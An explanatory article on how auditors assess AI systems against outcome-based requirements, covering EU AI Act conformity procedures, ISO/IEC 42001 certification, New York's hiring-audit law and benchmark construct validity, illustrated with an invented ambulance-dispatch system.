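# How auditors judge whether an AI system meets standards that state outcomes but not methods

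## Who assesses AI systems, and what a certificate covers

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process, organisation or person meets stated requirements. Makers of lifts, toys and medical devices have dealt with it for decades. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now face it too, because European law will soon require it for some systems and some customers want a certificate before they buy. AI is awkward to assess this way because an auditor must decide yes or no, yet many of the laws and standards that apply to AI require a result, such as a system that is trustworthy or accurate enough for its purpose, without giving a method for reaching that result or testing for it.

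The formal definition of a requirement is broad enough to include requirements that state only an outcome. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the catalogue edition of a technical report by the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, takes its terms from the international vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 17000, which defines a "specified requirement" as a "need or expectation that is stated". It can be detailed or general, so "the system shall be robust" and "the cable shall carry 16 amperes" are both requirements, though the first leaves the assessor far more to work out.

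### Who does the assessing

In first-party assessment, a developer assesses its own system and signs a declaration that it conforms. The developer knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a pass. In second-party assessment, a customer assesses a supplier. For example, a bank that wants to buy credit-scoring software may have its own staff check the supplier's records before it signs a contract, though it usually keeps the findings to itself. In third-party assessment, an independent body with no part in the sale does the work and issues a certificate that any buyer can rely on. Certifying a management system (discussed below) is always a third-party activity, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission's abstract of the standard for certifiers (IEC, 2015).

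Accreditation is a check on the independent assessors themselves. Each EU member state has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority, which checks that certification bodies, laboratories and inspectors are competent and impartial enough for the particular activity they offer. Germany's is the DAkkS. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement, and all four of its authors work at the DAkkS.

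The DAkkS accredits a certification body, the certification body audits a software company, and the company shows its certificate to customers. Accreditation bodies follow ISO/IEC 17011, certification bodies follow ISO/IEC 17021-1 or a related standard, and the client follows whichever standard it wants to be certified against. Accreditation bodies in different countries recognise one another's work through international agreements. These bodies don't repeat the audit of every client, so accreditation is evidence about the assessor and only indirectly about any one verdict.

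### Assessing a product, certifying a management system

The standard to which an assessor is accredited shows what it is competent to judge. ISO/IEC 17065 applies to bodies that certify products, processes and services, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 to bodies that certify management systems. Testing laboratories and inspection bodies have their own standards.

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and records through which an organisation runs some part of its business. An auditor certifying one might check that a company has a procedure for testing its models before release, that staff follow it, and that they keep the results. A product assessor would instead check whether a particular model passes. Readers can easily miss this difference when a company describes itself as "certified" on its website.

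Jacobs and colleagues argue that accreditation under ISO/IEC 17021-1 alone does not make a body competent to assess technical systems. The European association of accreditation bodies similarly recommends the product standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for the AI Act's own third-party procedure, because the assessor must examine technical documentation as well as the management system. It accepts ISO/IEC 17021-1 for some procedures under a few older product laws, such as those on radio equipment and recreational boats, but only if the auditors also show that they know the product.

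Product assessment alone is not sufficient for AI. An assessor learns little from a single inspection of a system that goes on learning after release, or whose behaviour nobody can predict well from its design. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the assessor must therefore also look at how the organisation handles changes and surprises. They want continued surveillance too, because it takes time to see whether the organisation follows its own procedures. Their argument is strongest for systems that change in use. For a model that stays fixed, a good test on representative data is very useful, at least until the data it receives in use begin to differ from the test data.

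### ISO/IEC 42001 and the three-year cycle

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. To be certified, an organisation needs an AI policy, a way of assessing the risks and impacts of its AI systems, controls to address those risks and impacts, and internal audits to check whether all this works. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not certify any model.

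Other documents set rules for the certifier. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard for bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the 2015 standard for certifiers of all types of management system. Much of the 2015 standard concerns competence. The American National Standards Institute's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* recounts that earlier rules relied largely on industry-specific qualifications, and that expectations varied between sectors and regions. The 2015 edition replaced those qualifications with a common framework of knowledge and skills. Two auditors are unlikely to agree without such a framework, though it does not guarantee that they will.

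IAS (2021), a set of slides from the International Accreditation Service, lays out the steps of an audit. The certification body first reviews the client's application to determine whether it is competent to do the audit, how long the audit will take and whether anything threatens its impartiality. If it declines the application, it records its reasons and informs the client. If it accepts, it works out what the audit team and the people who will decide on the certificate each need to know. The auditors gather evidence and make a recommendation, but different people must decide whether to grant the certificate.

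The initial audit has two stages. In stage one, the auditors read the client's documents and judge whether the client is ready for stage two. In stage two, they look for evidence that the organisation does what the documents describe, mostly through interviews, observation and records. A decision to certify starts a three-year cycle, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit in the third, before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system. *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* (iTeh Standards, 2015) also provides for special audits outside the cycle, and for complaints and appeals.

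This audit schedule suits organisations whose procedures change slowly. An AI developer may replace its main model several times between two visits, and the auditor then has to trust that the procedures still worked each time.

### The EU route for high-risk AI

ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires conformity assessment of "high-risk" AI systems before a provider sells them or puts them into service. The provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name.

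A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, rating credit and identifying people remotely by their faces. A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one, but only if the law covering that product requires an outside assessment.

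Articles 9 to 15 of the EU AI Act set the requirements for the system: risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 requires the provider, as an organisation, to have a quality management system. Article 43 sets out who assesses whether these requirements are met.

For most Annex III uses, including hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, the provider assesses itself, with no outside body involved. It checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act, a procedure that Annex VI calls internal control.

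Biometric systems are the exception. Their provider may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or "common specifications", the Act's substitute for them. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that has not fully applied either must go to a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated. (Police, immigration and asylum authorities have special rules.) The notified body examines both the quality management system and the technical documentation under Annex VII. Afterwards it monitors the quality management system and can retest the AI system.

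AI in regulated products follows the assessment procedure in the product law, with the AI requirements added. Jacobs and colleagues found that under the original Act some products could pass without anyone auditing the provider's quality management system. The Commission proposed to correct this in 2025, but its draft also dropped the points on technical documentation, so in some cases an assessor could have approved the provider without examining the AI. The European Union adopted the final amending law as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It requires the assessment to cover the quality management system, its later surveillance and the technical documentation.

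Manufacturers can still skip outside assessment if their product law allows this for those who follow harmonised standards. To do so, they must also have applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the AI requirements.

Two of the weaknesses Jacobs and colleagues identified remain. Most custom-made medical devices need no third-party assessment, even in the riskier classes, so an AI safety component inside one falls outside the high-risk category. Internal control also has no equivalent of a notified body's surveillance. The provider assesses its quality management system once and must repeat the assessment only after a substantial modification of the AI system.

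The person who approves or rejects a recruitment tool or credit-scoring model before launch works for the company that built it. Public authorities can investigate later. An outside auditor is involved only if the company hires one, for example to obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

### The position in December 2026

The European Union's amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, this was because standards, guidance and national authorities were late. A provider that puts a given type and model on the market before the relevant date can generally keep selling it without a new assessment as long as its design stays the same. Many systems may therefore reach the market without ever being assessed under Article 43.

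It is uncertain whether any notified body has been fully designated under the AI Act. Some anonymous websites reported designations by early 2026, but this is weak evidence. The Act provides a stopgap for products but not for biometrics. Bodies already designated under a product law may assess the AI as well, provided that earlier checks on them covered certain requirements of the AI Act. They must apply for designation under the Act by 28 January 2028.

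The standards are also late. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In October 2025 the two organisations adopted a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes as exceptional and temporary. A draft that gets a positive result in the public enquiry can skip the formal vote, and the comments from the enquiry are held for the next version. This saves time, but the first editions may be published with known objections unanswered.

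One harmonised standard is now in place under the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems for AI providers, on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The standard mainly supports Article 17, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* overstates its effect in saying that it "changes everything". ISO/IEC 42001 covers a similar subject but is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so a certificate for it brings no legal presumption of conformity.

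The table uses the titles of the drafts in Portail Qualité's July 2026 list to match them to the articles they concern. According to the European Parliament, everything except EN 18286 was still in development in October.

| AI Act | Subject | European standard | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 9 | Risk management | prEN 18228 | Draft |
| Article 10 | Data | prEN 18284 (datasets), prEN 18283 (bias) | Drafts |
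| Article 11 | Technical documentation | No separate standard listed | – |
| Article 12 | Record-keeping | prEN 18229-1 (logging) | Draft |
| Article 13 | Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Article 14 | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Article 15 | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | prEN 18282 (cybersecurity), prEN 18281 (computer vision) | Drafts |
| Article 17 | Quality management system | EN 18286 | Cited October 2026 |
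| Article 43 | Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Draft |

Under the European Commission's standardisation request, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform with whichever of Articles 9 to 15 the standard covers. No provider can claim that presumption today, because CEN and CENELEC have not finished the drafts and the Commission has not cited them. Until then, anyone who assesses an AI system against those articles has to start from the articles' own wording. If the drafts were still unfinished in December 2027, and no common specifications had replaced them, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body.

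## What an outcome clause leaves open

Most requirements in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act state an outcome. The kind of requirement determines how much an assessor must decide alone.

### Method, outcome and management

A bank that uses a model to decide who gets a loan may face three kinds of requirement. A method requirement specifies what the bank must do, such as test the model on at least 10,000 past applications and report error rates for men and women separately. An outcome requirement, or outcome clause, specifies only the result, such as that the model must be accurate enough for lending decisions. Under a management requirement, the bank must have a process, such as a written procedure for testing the model before each release. An auditor can check the method requirement by reading the test report, and the management requirement by reading the procedure and a sample of records.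 To check the outcome clause, the auditor first has to settle what "accurate enough" means.

Decker (2018), in *Goals-Based and Rules-Based Approaches to Regulation*, a paper for the British government, makes the same distinction for regulation in general, using motorway speed as an example. With a limit of 70 miles per hour, the regulator decides in advance what counts as safe, and a police officer can check compliance with a speed camera. If the law instead requires people to drive no faster than is prudent, drivers must decide what speed is prudent as they drive, and the officer must judge whether they were right. The speed limit is easier to enforce, but a driver can comply with it and still be unsafe, for example by driving at 69 in thick fog.

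Decker found that regulators rarely use any of these approaches in a pure form, and the AI Act also mixes them. Article 9 obliges a provider to run a risk management system, which is a management requirement, but that system must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, which is an outcome. Mökander, Axente and colleagues (2021), in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, noticed the mixture in the Commission's original draft, where some duties concerned the organisation's conduct and others the technical properties of the system. Evidence that a provider meets one kind of requirement does not show that it meets the other. A provider can produce a complete risk register, with an owner and a date for every entry, and still sell a system whose remaining risk is unacceptable.

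### The wording of the main texts

International (ISO) standards on AI define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The definition leaves open whose expectations count. An employer may expect hiring software to save time, while an applicant expects it to treat a gap in a CV fairly, and the same tool can satisfy the employer but fail the applicant. The definition also leaves open who should verify that expectations are met, and how.

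In the ISO vocabulary for quality management, validation means confirming with objective evidence that a product meets the requirements for a specific intended use. A company that has validated a model for sorting customer emails therefore can't rely on that validation when it uses the model to sort job applications. But validation depends on someone having already written down the requirements for the intended use. If the only requirement is that the system should work well, auditors have nothing specific to compare the evidence with.

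The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted this definition in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of 2023. A reliable system is one that performs as required for a given time under given conditions. (Auditors also call an assessment reliable if a different assessor would reach the same result.) The framework lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and NIST treats it as the basis for the others. The framework sets no minimum level of validity or reliability.

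The AI Act's phrases bind providers, or will once the high-risk duties apply, but they are no more exact. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 10 requires training and testing data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the system's purpose. The data behind a hiring tool might match real applicants by sex but include hardly anyone over 55, or hardly anyone writing in a second language. The provider has to decide which characteristics matter and how close the match must be.

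Article 9 requires the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the provider has applied its controls, to be "acceptable". The provider is the first to judge whether it is, although in hiring, applicants bear most of the risk.

In 2021, Mökander and colleagues asked the EU to translate the vague concepts in its proposed AI Act into verifiable criteria. The final Act left most of those criteria to be set in harmonised standards.

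### Threshold, measurement and trade-off

An auditor can't tell from a phrase like "appropriate accuracy" whether 90% is enough. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds fixed beforehand, but providers choose the figures. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a general AI standard can't set these figures either. A miss rate that people tolerate in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that helps doctors diagnose disease. They propose that general standards describe the types of tests and that separate profiles for medicine, transport or banking set the pass marks. This seems right, but the pass marks remain open until someone writes the profiles.

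An agreed way to measure may be missing as well, and a threshold is of little use without one. Suppose that 1,000 patients use a skin-cancer screening tool and that 50 of them have cancer. Here are three possible models:

| Model | Cancers found (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nobody | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Cautious | 48 | 190 | 80.8% |
| Selective | 42 | 38 | 95.4% |

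If accuracy means the share of correct answers, a 90% threshold would pass the model that flags nobody and fail the one that finds the most cancers. A drafter could choose a different measure, such as the share of cancers found, but the word "accuracy" alone doesn't determine which measure applies. Other properties have fewer measures to choose from. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), AI auditors lack the established tools and metrics that financial auditors have, and dataset quality has no standard metrics.

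The table also shows a trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. The cautious model finds six more cancers than the selective one but raises 152 more false alarms. Which model is better depends on how many needless biopsies an early diagnosis is worth, so more precise measurement won't settle the question. Requirements can conflict in the same way. An auditor needs to know applicants' race to test a hiring tool for racial bias, but an employer that takes privacy seriously may prefer never to collect it. Article 9 requires providers to strike an appropriate balance between the Act's requirements, but this clause also states an outcome without a method.

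### New York's hiring law: a formula with no pass mark

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which covers hiring software, partly specifies how to measure bias but sets no threshold for an acceptable result. It bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

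The city's rules prescribe how to calculate an impact ratio. The auditor works out a selection rate, the share of applicants the tool moves forward, for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. Each group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. For a tool that scores people, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median.

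US regulators have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no such minimum. In the city's worked example of a proper audit, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" gives Asian women an impact ratio of 0.33. Under the official guidance, the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to the results, so an employer can publish a ratio that low and still comply with it, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

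Even the calculation leaves much to the auditor. Where past data are too few for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use "test data" from elsewhere. The city has not defined statistical significance. It has also set no requirements for test data, which it says allows flexibility in a fast-moving field. Cen and Alur (2024) add in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules let the auditor, or some future standards body, decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

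Employers have even more freedom, because they decide whether the law covers them. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies can buy the same software and have different duties depending on how they describe their hiring process. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this "unfettered discretion".

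Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, studied how employers responded to the law. In late 2023 they had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. The searches and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). Of the 26 employers that answered the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool fell outside the law.

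These percentages aren't compliance rates, because an employer without a report may use no such tool, may have decided its tool is out of scope, or may be breaking the law, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Their sample also came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

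Nearly all of the 386 impact ratios in those early reports were above 0.8, but the published reports may not represent the market. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A company with a poor result has good reason to withhold it, because a published ratio could help someone sue the company.

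*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports a less favourable result from a larger collection. It covers every audit the researchers could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because an audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to place it in the 53%.

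Their other results bear more directly on whether a prescribed formula is enough:

- 54% of the audits had a ratio above 1. The city's definition rules this out, since it divides by the highest rate. Auditors had mostly disagreed about which groups were eligible to be the comparison group.
- 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If 40 of 100 known applicants from a group advance, and another 100 applicants of unknown background could all belong to it, the group's true selection rate is anywhere from 20% (40 of 200) to 70% (140 of 200). On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios could fall below 0.8. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28%.
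- 16% of the reports used test data. In some cases, the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator, so the audit may have revealed nothing about the tool.

Official reviewers disagreed too. The New York State Comptroller re-examined the published audits of 32 companies after the city's enforcement agency had checked them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the agency had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The agency has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations. WilmerHale expects the agency to enforce the city's laws more aggressively in general under its new commissioner (*Don’t Try This in New York City*, 2026). *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

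Researchers could find the impossible ratios in New York only because the city had published a formula to check them against. The worst audits came from the part of the method that the city had left open. New York's experience therefore doesn't show that prescribing a method is futile.

### The case for leaving methods out

Supporters of outcome clauses can argue that the law should state the result and let providers choose how to reach it and how to prove it. In their view, AI methods change so quickly that any method written into a law or standard will soon be out of date, and companies will go on using the approved method after a better one has appeared. They can add that many important properties have no settled test, so drafters have no sound method to prescribe.

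Many governments favor goals-based regulation. Decker notes that the OECD has long preferred it wherever possible, and that regulators consider it best suited to fast-moving, innovative sectors.

The way developers build AI systems changes quickly, but the way auditors measure results changes much less. A selection rate means the same thing whether it comes from a 2010 decision tree or a large language model. A standard can therefore specify how to measure results without specifying how to design the system. Some measurements do become outdated, particularly benchmarks and attack tests for language models, so standards that include them need regular revision. Standards are easier to revise than laws, which is a reason to put the measurement methods in standards.

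Bisconti and Galisai largely accept that there are no settled tests. The same model can give different outputs to the same input, small shifts in the data can sharply reduce its performance, and bias depends on context in a way a single score can't capture. They still think standards can require useful tests. A laboratory could repeat a measurement under controlled changes, report how much the result varies and give a confidence interval. "Reproducible" would then mean that the measured property stays stable even though individual outputs differ.

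If the experts drafting a standard can't say how to test for robustness, the auditor who has to judge a system's robustness can't either. Leaving the method out passes the problem to someone with less time and less expertise, and different auditors may well solve it differently.

The worry about frozen practice has the best historical support. Decker cites the US presidential inquiry into the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which concluded that regulation had turned staff into "rule-following automatons" with too little training in the principles of reactor safety. He also mentions American nursing homes, where detailed rules produced absurd behaviour, partly because nobody could reduce an aim such as a homelike environment to a list of rules.

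A drafter can prescribe a method without making it the only one allowed. Harmonised standards under the AI Act work this way, since a provider may use a different method if it can show that the result still meets the law. New York City's rule on test data shows the risk of leaving the method entirely open. The city did so to let best practices develop, but the practices that developed included using random numbers as test data.

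The freedom to choose methods is also harder for smaller companies to manage. A large developer can employ people to work out what "appropriate" means. Decker reports that under some goals-based regimes smaller firms did too much or too little, and that a consulting industry grew up to advise them.

### New Zealand's leaking houses

In the early 1990s, New Zealand replaced detailed local building rules with a national code based on performance. The code required buildings to adequately resist moisture from outside but let builders choose how. Over the next decade, builders put up many houses with cladding that let water in and trapped it, rotting the timber frames. Decker gives an estimate of 42,000 affected homes and a cost of 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars.

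Building methods were changing at the time, as AI methods are now, and the code's flexibility let builders adopt new kinds of wall before anyone knew how they would age. The desired outcome was much clearer than most of those in the AI Act, since everyone agrees that a house should keep the rain out. But inspectors had to approve the walls years before the rot appeared, so in practice they were predicting whether an unfamiliar design would last. If the code had prescribed a proven wall design, inspectors wouldn't have had to make that prediction, but some good new designs would also have been excluded.

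The case is weaker evidence against outcome clauses than it appears from the figures. Decker writes only that commentators have argued the approach contributed. A prescribed method also failed, because one of the published methods that officials had to accept under the code came to permit untreated timber framing, which rots faster once wet. As of 2015, when he finished the paper, Decker had found little research that systematically compares the two approaches, in building or any other field.

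How well the comparison applies to AI depends on how soon failures become visible. A hiring tool can make thousands of decisions in a month, so an employer that records them can measure selection rates long before a house would have begun to rot. An outcome clause on selection rates is therefore workable, provided that someone collects and reviews the data. It is much harder to find out whether the tool rejected people who would have done the job well, because employers seldom learn what became of the applicants they turned away. A law that requires a hiring tool to be accurate in that sense also needs to prescribe a way to check, such as following up a sample of rejected applicants. Otherwise the auditor, like the building inspector, will be unable to tell whether the requirement has been met.

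## Turning an outcome into something an auditor can check

An audit criterion is a statement specific enough for an auditor to compare with evidence. To turn "the system shall be valid" into one, somebody has to define the system's intended use, split "valid" into properties, choose a measure or record for each property, set an acceptable level, choose a sample, and write down the reasons for these choices.

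In an invented example, an ambulance service buys software that listens while a call handler questions a caller. The software estimates how urgent the call is, places it in a ranked list of calls waiting for an ambulance, and flags it if the patient's life may be in danger. A dispatcher sees the list and decides where to send the ambulances. Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that prioritize emergency calls, so the provider would assess this one itself, but the ambulance service also wants an outside auditor to confirm that the software is valid. All figures in the example are illustrative.

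### Intended use and properties

Under the AI Act, the provider defines the system's intended use, including the context and conditions of use, in its instructions, technical documentation and sales material. The auditor can check that these agree. If the provider advertises support for "any language" but its technical documentation covers only English, the auditor has found a problem before testing the system.

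The provider might limit the software to medical calls in English, from adults or children in one region, with a dispatcher who can overrule the ranking. A test on calls to the fire service would then be irrelevant, and a test on adult callers alone would be incomplete.

"Valid" then has to become a list of properties. A standards committee often draws up a general list, and the provider decides which entries matter for its own system. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, published an early list of this kind, an assessment catalogue that first appeared in German in 2021. Most of them worked at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS. They divide reliability into five risk areas, which for the ambulance software would be:

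- ordinary calls, where the software should put the most urgent patients first
- disturbed calls, such as those with traffic noise or a poor connection
- calls outside the intended use, such as one in Polish, which the software should detect and leave to a human
- uncertainty, meaning how well the software's stated confidence matches how often it is right
- change over time, for example when an epidemic brings unfamiliar symptoms.

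Under the catalogue, the provider narrows the list with a risk analysis. It rates the damage that a failure in each dimension could cause as low, medium or high, and can ignore any dimension rated low. It can't rate reliability low, because a system whose errors hardly matter might as well produce random outputs.

The auditor seldom writes the list but should look for gaps in it. For instance, none of the five areas above directly covers false alarms, and dispatchers who see too many may start ignoring the flags.

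### Choosing a measure

Testing whether the software recognises life-threatening calls requires knowing which calls were life-threatening. The cheapest source is the priority code that the dispatcher entered at the time, but if the software repeats a dispatcher's mistake, it will be marked correct. The ambulance crew's findings are closer to the truth, although a patient may have got better or worse before the crew arrived. A panel of emergency doctors could listen to the recordings and read the hospital records. This costs much more, and the doctors will sometimes disagree.

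The provider normally makes this choice. A committee could make it for all providers in a standard for ambulance services, but not in a general AI standard. Suppose the provider chooses the panel and defines a life-threatening call as one where the patient needed treatment within minutes to survive. Two doctors judge each call, and a third settles disagreements. The measure is the share of life-threatening calls that the software flagged.

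Some properties need a record instead of a number. To check that dispatchers can overrule the ranking, an auditor might ask for a log of the times they did so. Poretschkin and colleagues allow qualitative criteria where numbers don't work. For some properties, such as how well experts can understand an explanation of the system's output, they also expect the provider to say why it could not use a quantitative criterion.

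### Construct validity

A measure has construct validity if it captures the property it is named after. The term comes from psychology, where a construct is an attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence. The ability to recognise a medical emergency from a phone call is also a construct, because an auditor has to infer it from the flags and outcomes they can observe.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets out the kinds of evidence that bear on construct validity, and each suggests a check on the ambulance measure:

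| Evidence | General question | Check for the ambulance software |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover the whole construct? | Do the test calls include strokes and overdoses as well as cardiac arrests? |
| Criterion | Do scores agree with an outside outcome? | Did the flagged patients turn out to need intensive care? |
| Convergent | Do related measures agree? | Do the doctors' panel and the ambulance crews' findings favour the same products? |
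| Discriminant | Are scores independent of unrelated things? | Do scores stay the same whether callers shout or speak quietly? |

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a measure can miss its construct. The measure may cover only part of the construct, as a test made up entirely of cardiac arrests would. Its score may also rise because of something irrelevant. If most callers in the life-threatening test calls are shouting, software that only detects shouting will score well but miss a quiet caller who describes a stroke.

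Providers can often save money by citing a benchmark, a ready-made set of test questions with a scoring rule, instead of building their own test. A provider whose software uses a language model might report a high score on a benchmark of medical questions. That score may be correct and still be little evidence of how well the software handles emergency calls, where the information comes from a frightened person who doesn't know the medical terms.

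Benchmarks are often poorly justified even for their stated purpose. Bean and colleagues screened 46,114 articles from major conferences and selected 445 that presented benchmarks. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), more than half of these benchmarks relied on a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and almost half came without any argument or evidence that they measured it. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) warns that a benchmark's stated goal may match a user's purpose while its questions measure something else.

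Desai, Truong and colleagues tested for this directly in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026). They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks and ranked the models on each. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, models that do well on one should generally do well on the other, so the researchers compared the rankings across 48 of the benchmarks. They left out the other eight because those barely separated the models or had formatting problems.

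Benchmarks for the same safety concept often ranked models differently. For bias, refusing harmful requests and detecting unsafe content, the correlation between two benchmarks' rankings was frequently close to zero or negative. Benchmarks for reasoning and knowledge did not clearly distinguish the two concepts, because their rankings agreed about as well across the concepts as within each one.

Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. When Desai and colleagues grouped the benchmarks only by whether they used another language model as the judge, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

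Their most useful example for auditors is BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model that answers "John" may be biased or may just reason badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than on other bias benchmarks. Yet BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a commercial model. An auditor who accepts a high score as proof of fairness may be mistaking good reasoning for a lack of bias.

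The safety benchmarks may still be well made despite these findings. Bias may consist of several distinct properties that have no reason to correlate, as Desai and colleagues acknowledge. Some models are also better at nearly everything, which could explain part of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge. But the auditor still has a problem, because if "bias" covers several unrelated properties, a provider can report the benchmark on which its model does best, and the standard's wording won't rule that out.

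OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, was one of the benchmarks that did well. Its rankings agreed far better with those of other over-refusal benchmarks than with those of any capability benchmark in the comparison. Researchers had introduced over-refusal tests for a narrow purpose, to catch excessive caution that ordinary refusal tests miss. A standards committee that wants a usable test should probably start with a similarly narrow property.

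*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls for evaluators to go further and apply formal models from measurement theory to benchmark results. This would help benchmark designers and the committees that choose benchmarks. An auditor assessing a single ambulance system has too few results for such an analysis and will rely on simpler checks like those in the table above.

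### The level, the sample and the reasons

The provider also sets the acceptable level in most cases. Poretschkin and colleagues give no general thresholds, for the same reason that Bisconti and Galisai would leave pass marks to sector profiles. The provider must choose a target range and justify it for its own application.

For the ambulance software, the provider might set the required recognition rate for life-threatening calls at 90%. Suppose the service receives 50,000 calls a year, of which 4%, or 2,000, are life-threatening. A 90% threshold would allow the software to miss 200 of them, and a 95% threshold would allow 100. The provider could defend 90% by showing that dispatchers working without the software recognise only 85% of such calls. It could add that a stricter setting would produce more flags than dispatchers can handle.

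How many missed emergencies to accept is a medical and political decision. The ambulance service's own doctors are better placed to make it than a software company or an auditor, neither of which has any special authority over it. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) recommends involving experts in the field before the acceptance criteria are settled, because problems are harder to correct once testing has begun.

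The provider usually supplies the test sample as well, although an auditor can obtain stronger evidence by running independent tests. A month of consecutive calls would resemble what the service receives, but a random 1,000 calls would include only about 40 life-threatening ones. If one caller in ten has a first language other than English, only about four of those 40 calls would come from that group, far too few to judge how the software treats them. The provider can add more of the rare calls, as long as it reports them separately or adjusts the overall figure.

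The alternative is a convenience sample, made up of whatever calls are at hand. These may be calls that someone has already transcribed, which are likely to be the clearest. AI researchers often use such samples. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that in Bean and colleagues' review, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A convenience sample can give the same score every time and still leave out much of what the software will encounter.

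Test calls must also be separate from the calls the provider used to train the software. In a simple setting, Poretschkin and colleagues would like the provider to test every combination of conditions, such as every mix of colour, variety and size for a machine that sorts apples. Nobody can list every kind of emergency call, so the provider would need to argue that its sample covers the important ones, and to keep checking new kinds of calls once the software is in use.

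Finally, the provider writes down its reasons for the level it chose, and the auditor judges them. The auditor can check a reason such as "Dispatchers recognised 85% of the life-threatening calls in the same sample", but has almost nothing to examine in "We followed industry practice". The date of the document also matters, because a provider that sees the results first can choose a level that its software has already reached.

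### Three criteria for one word

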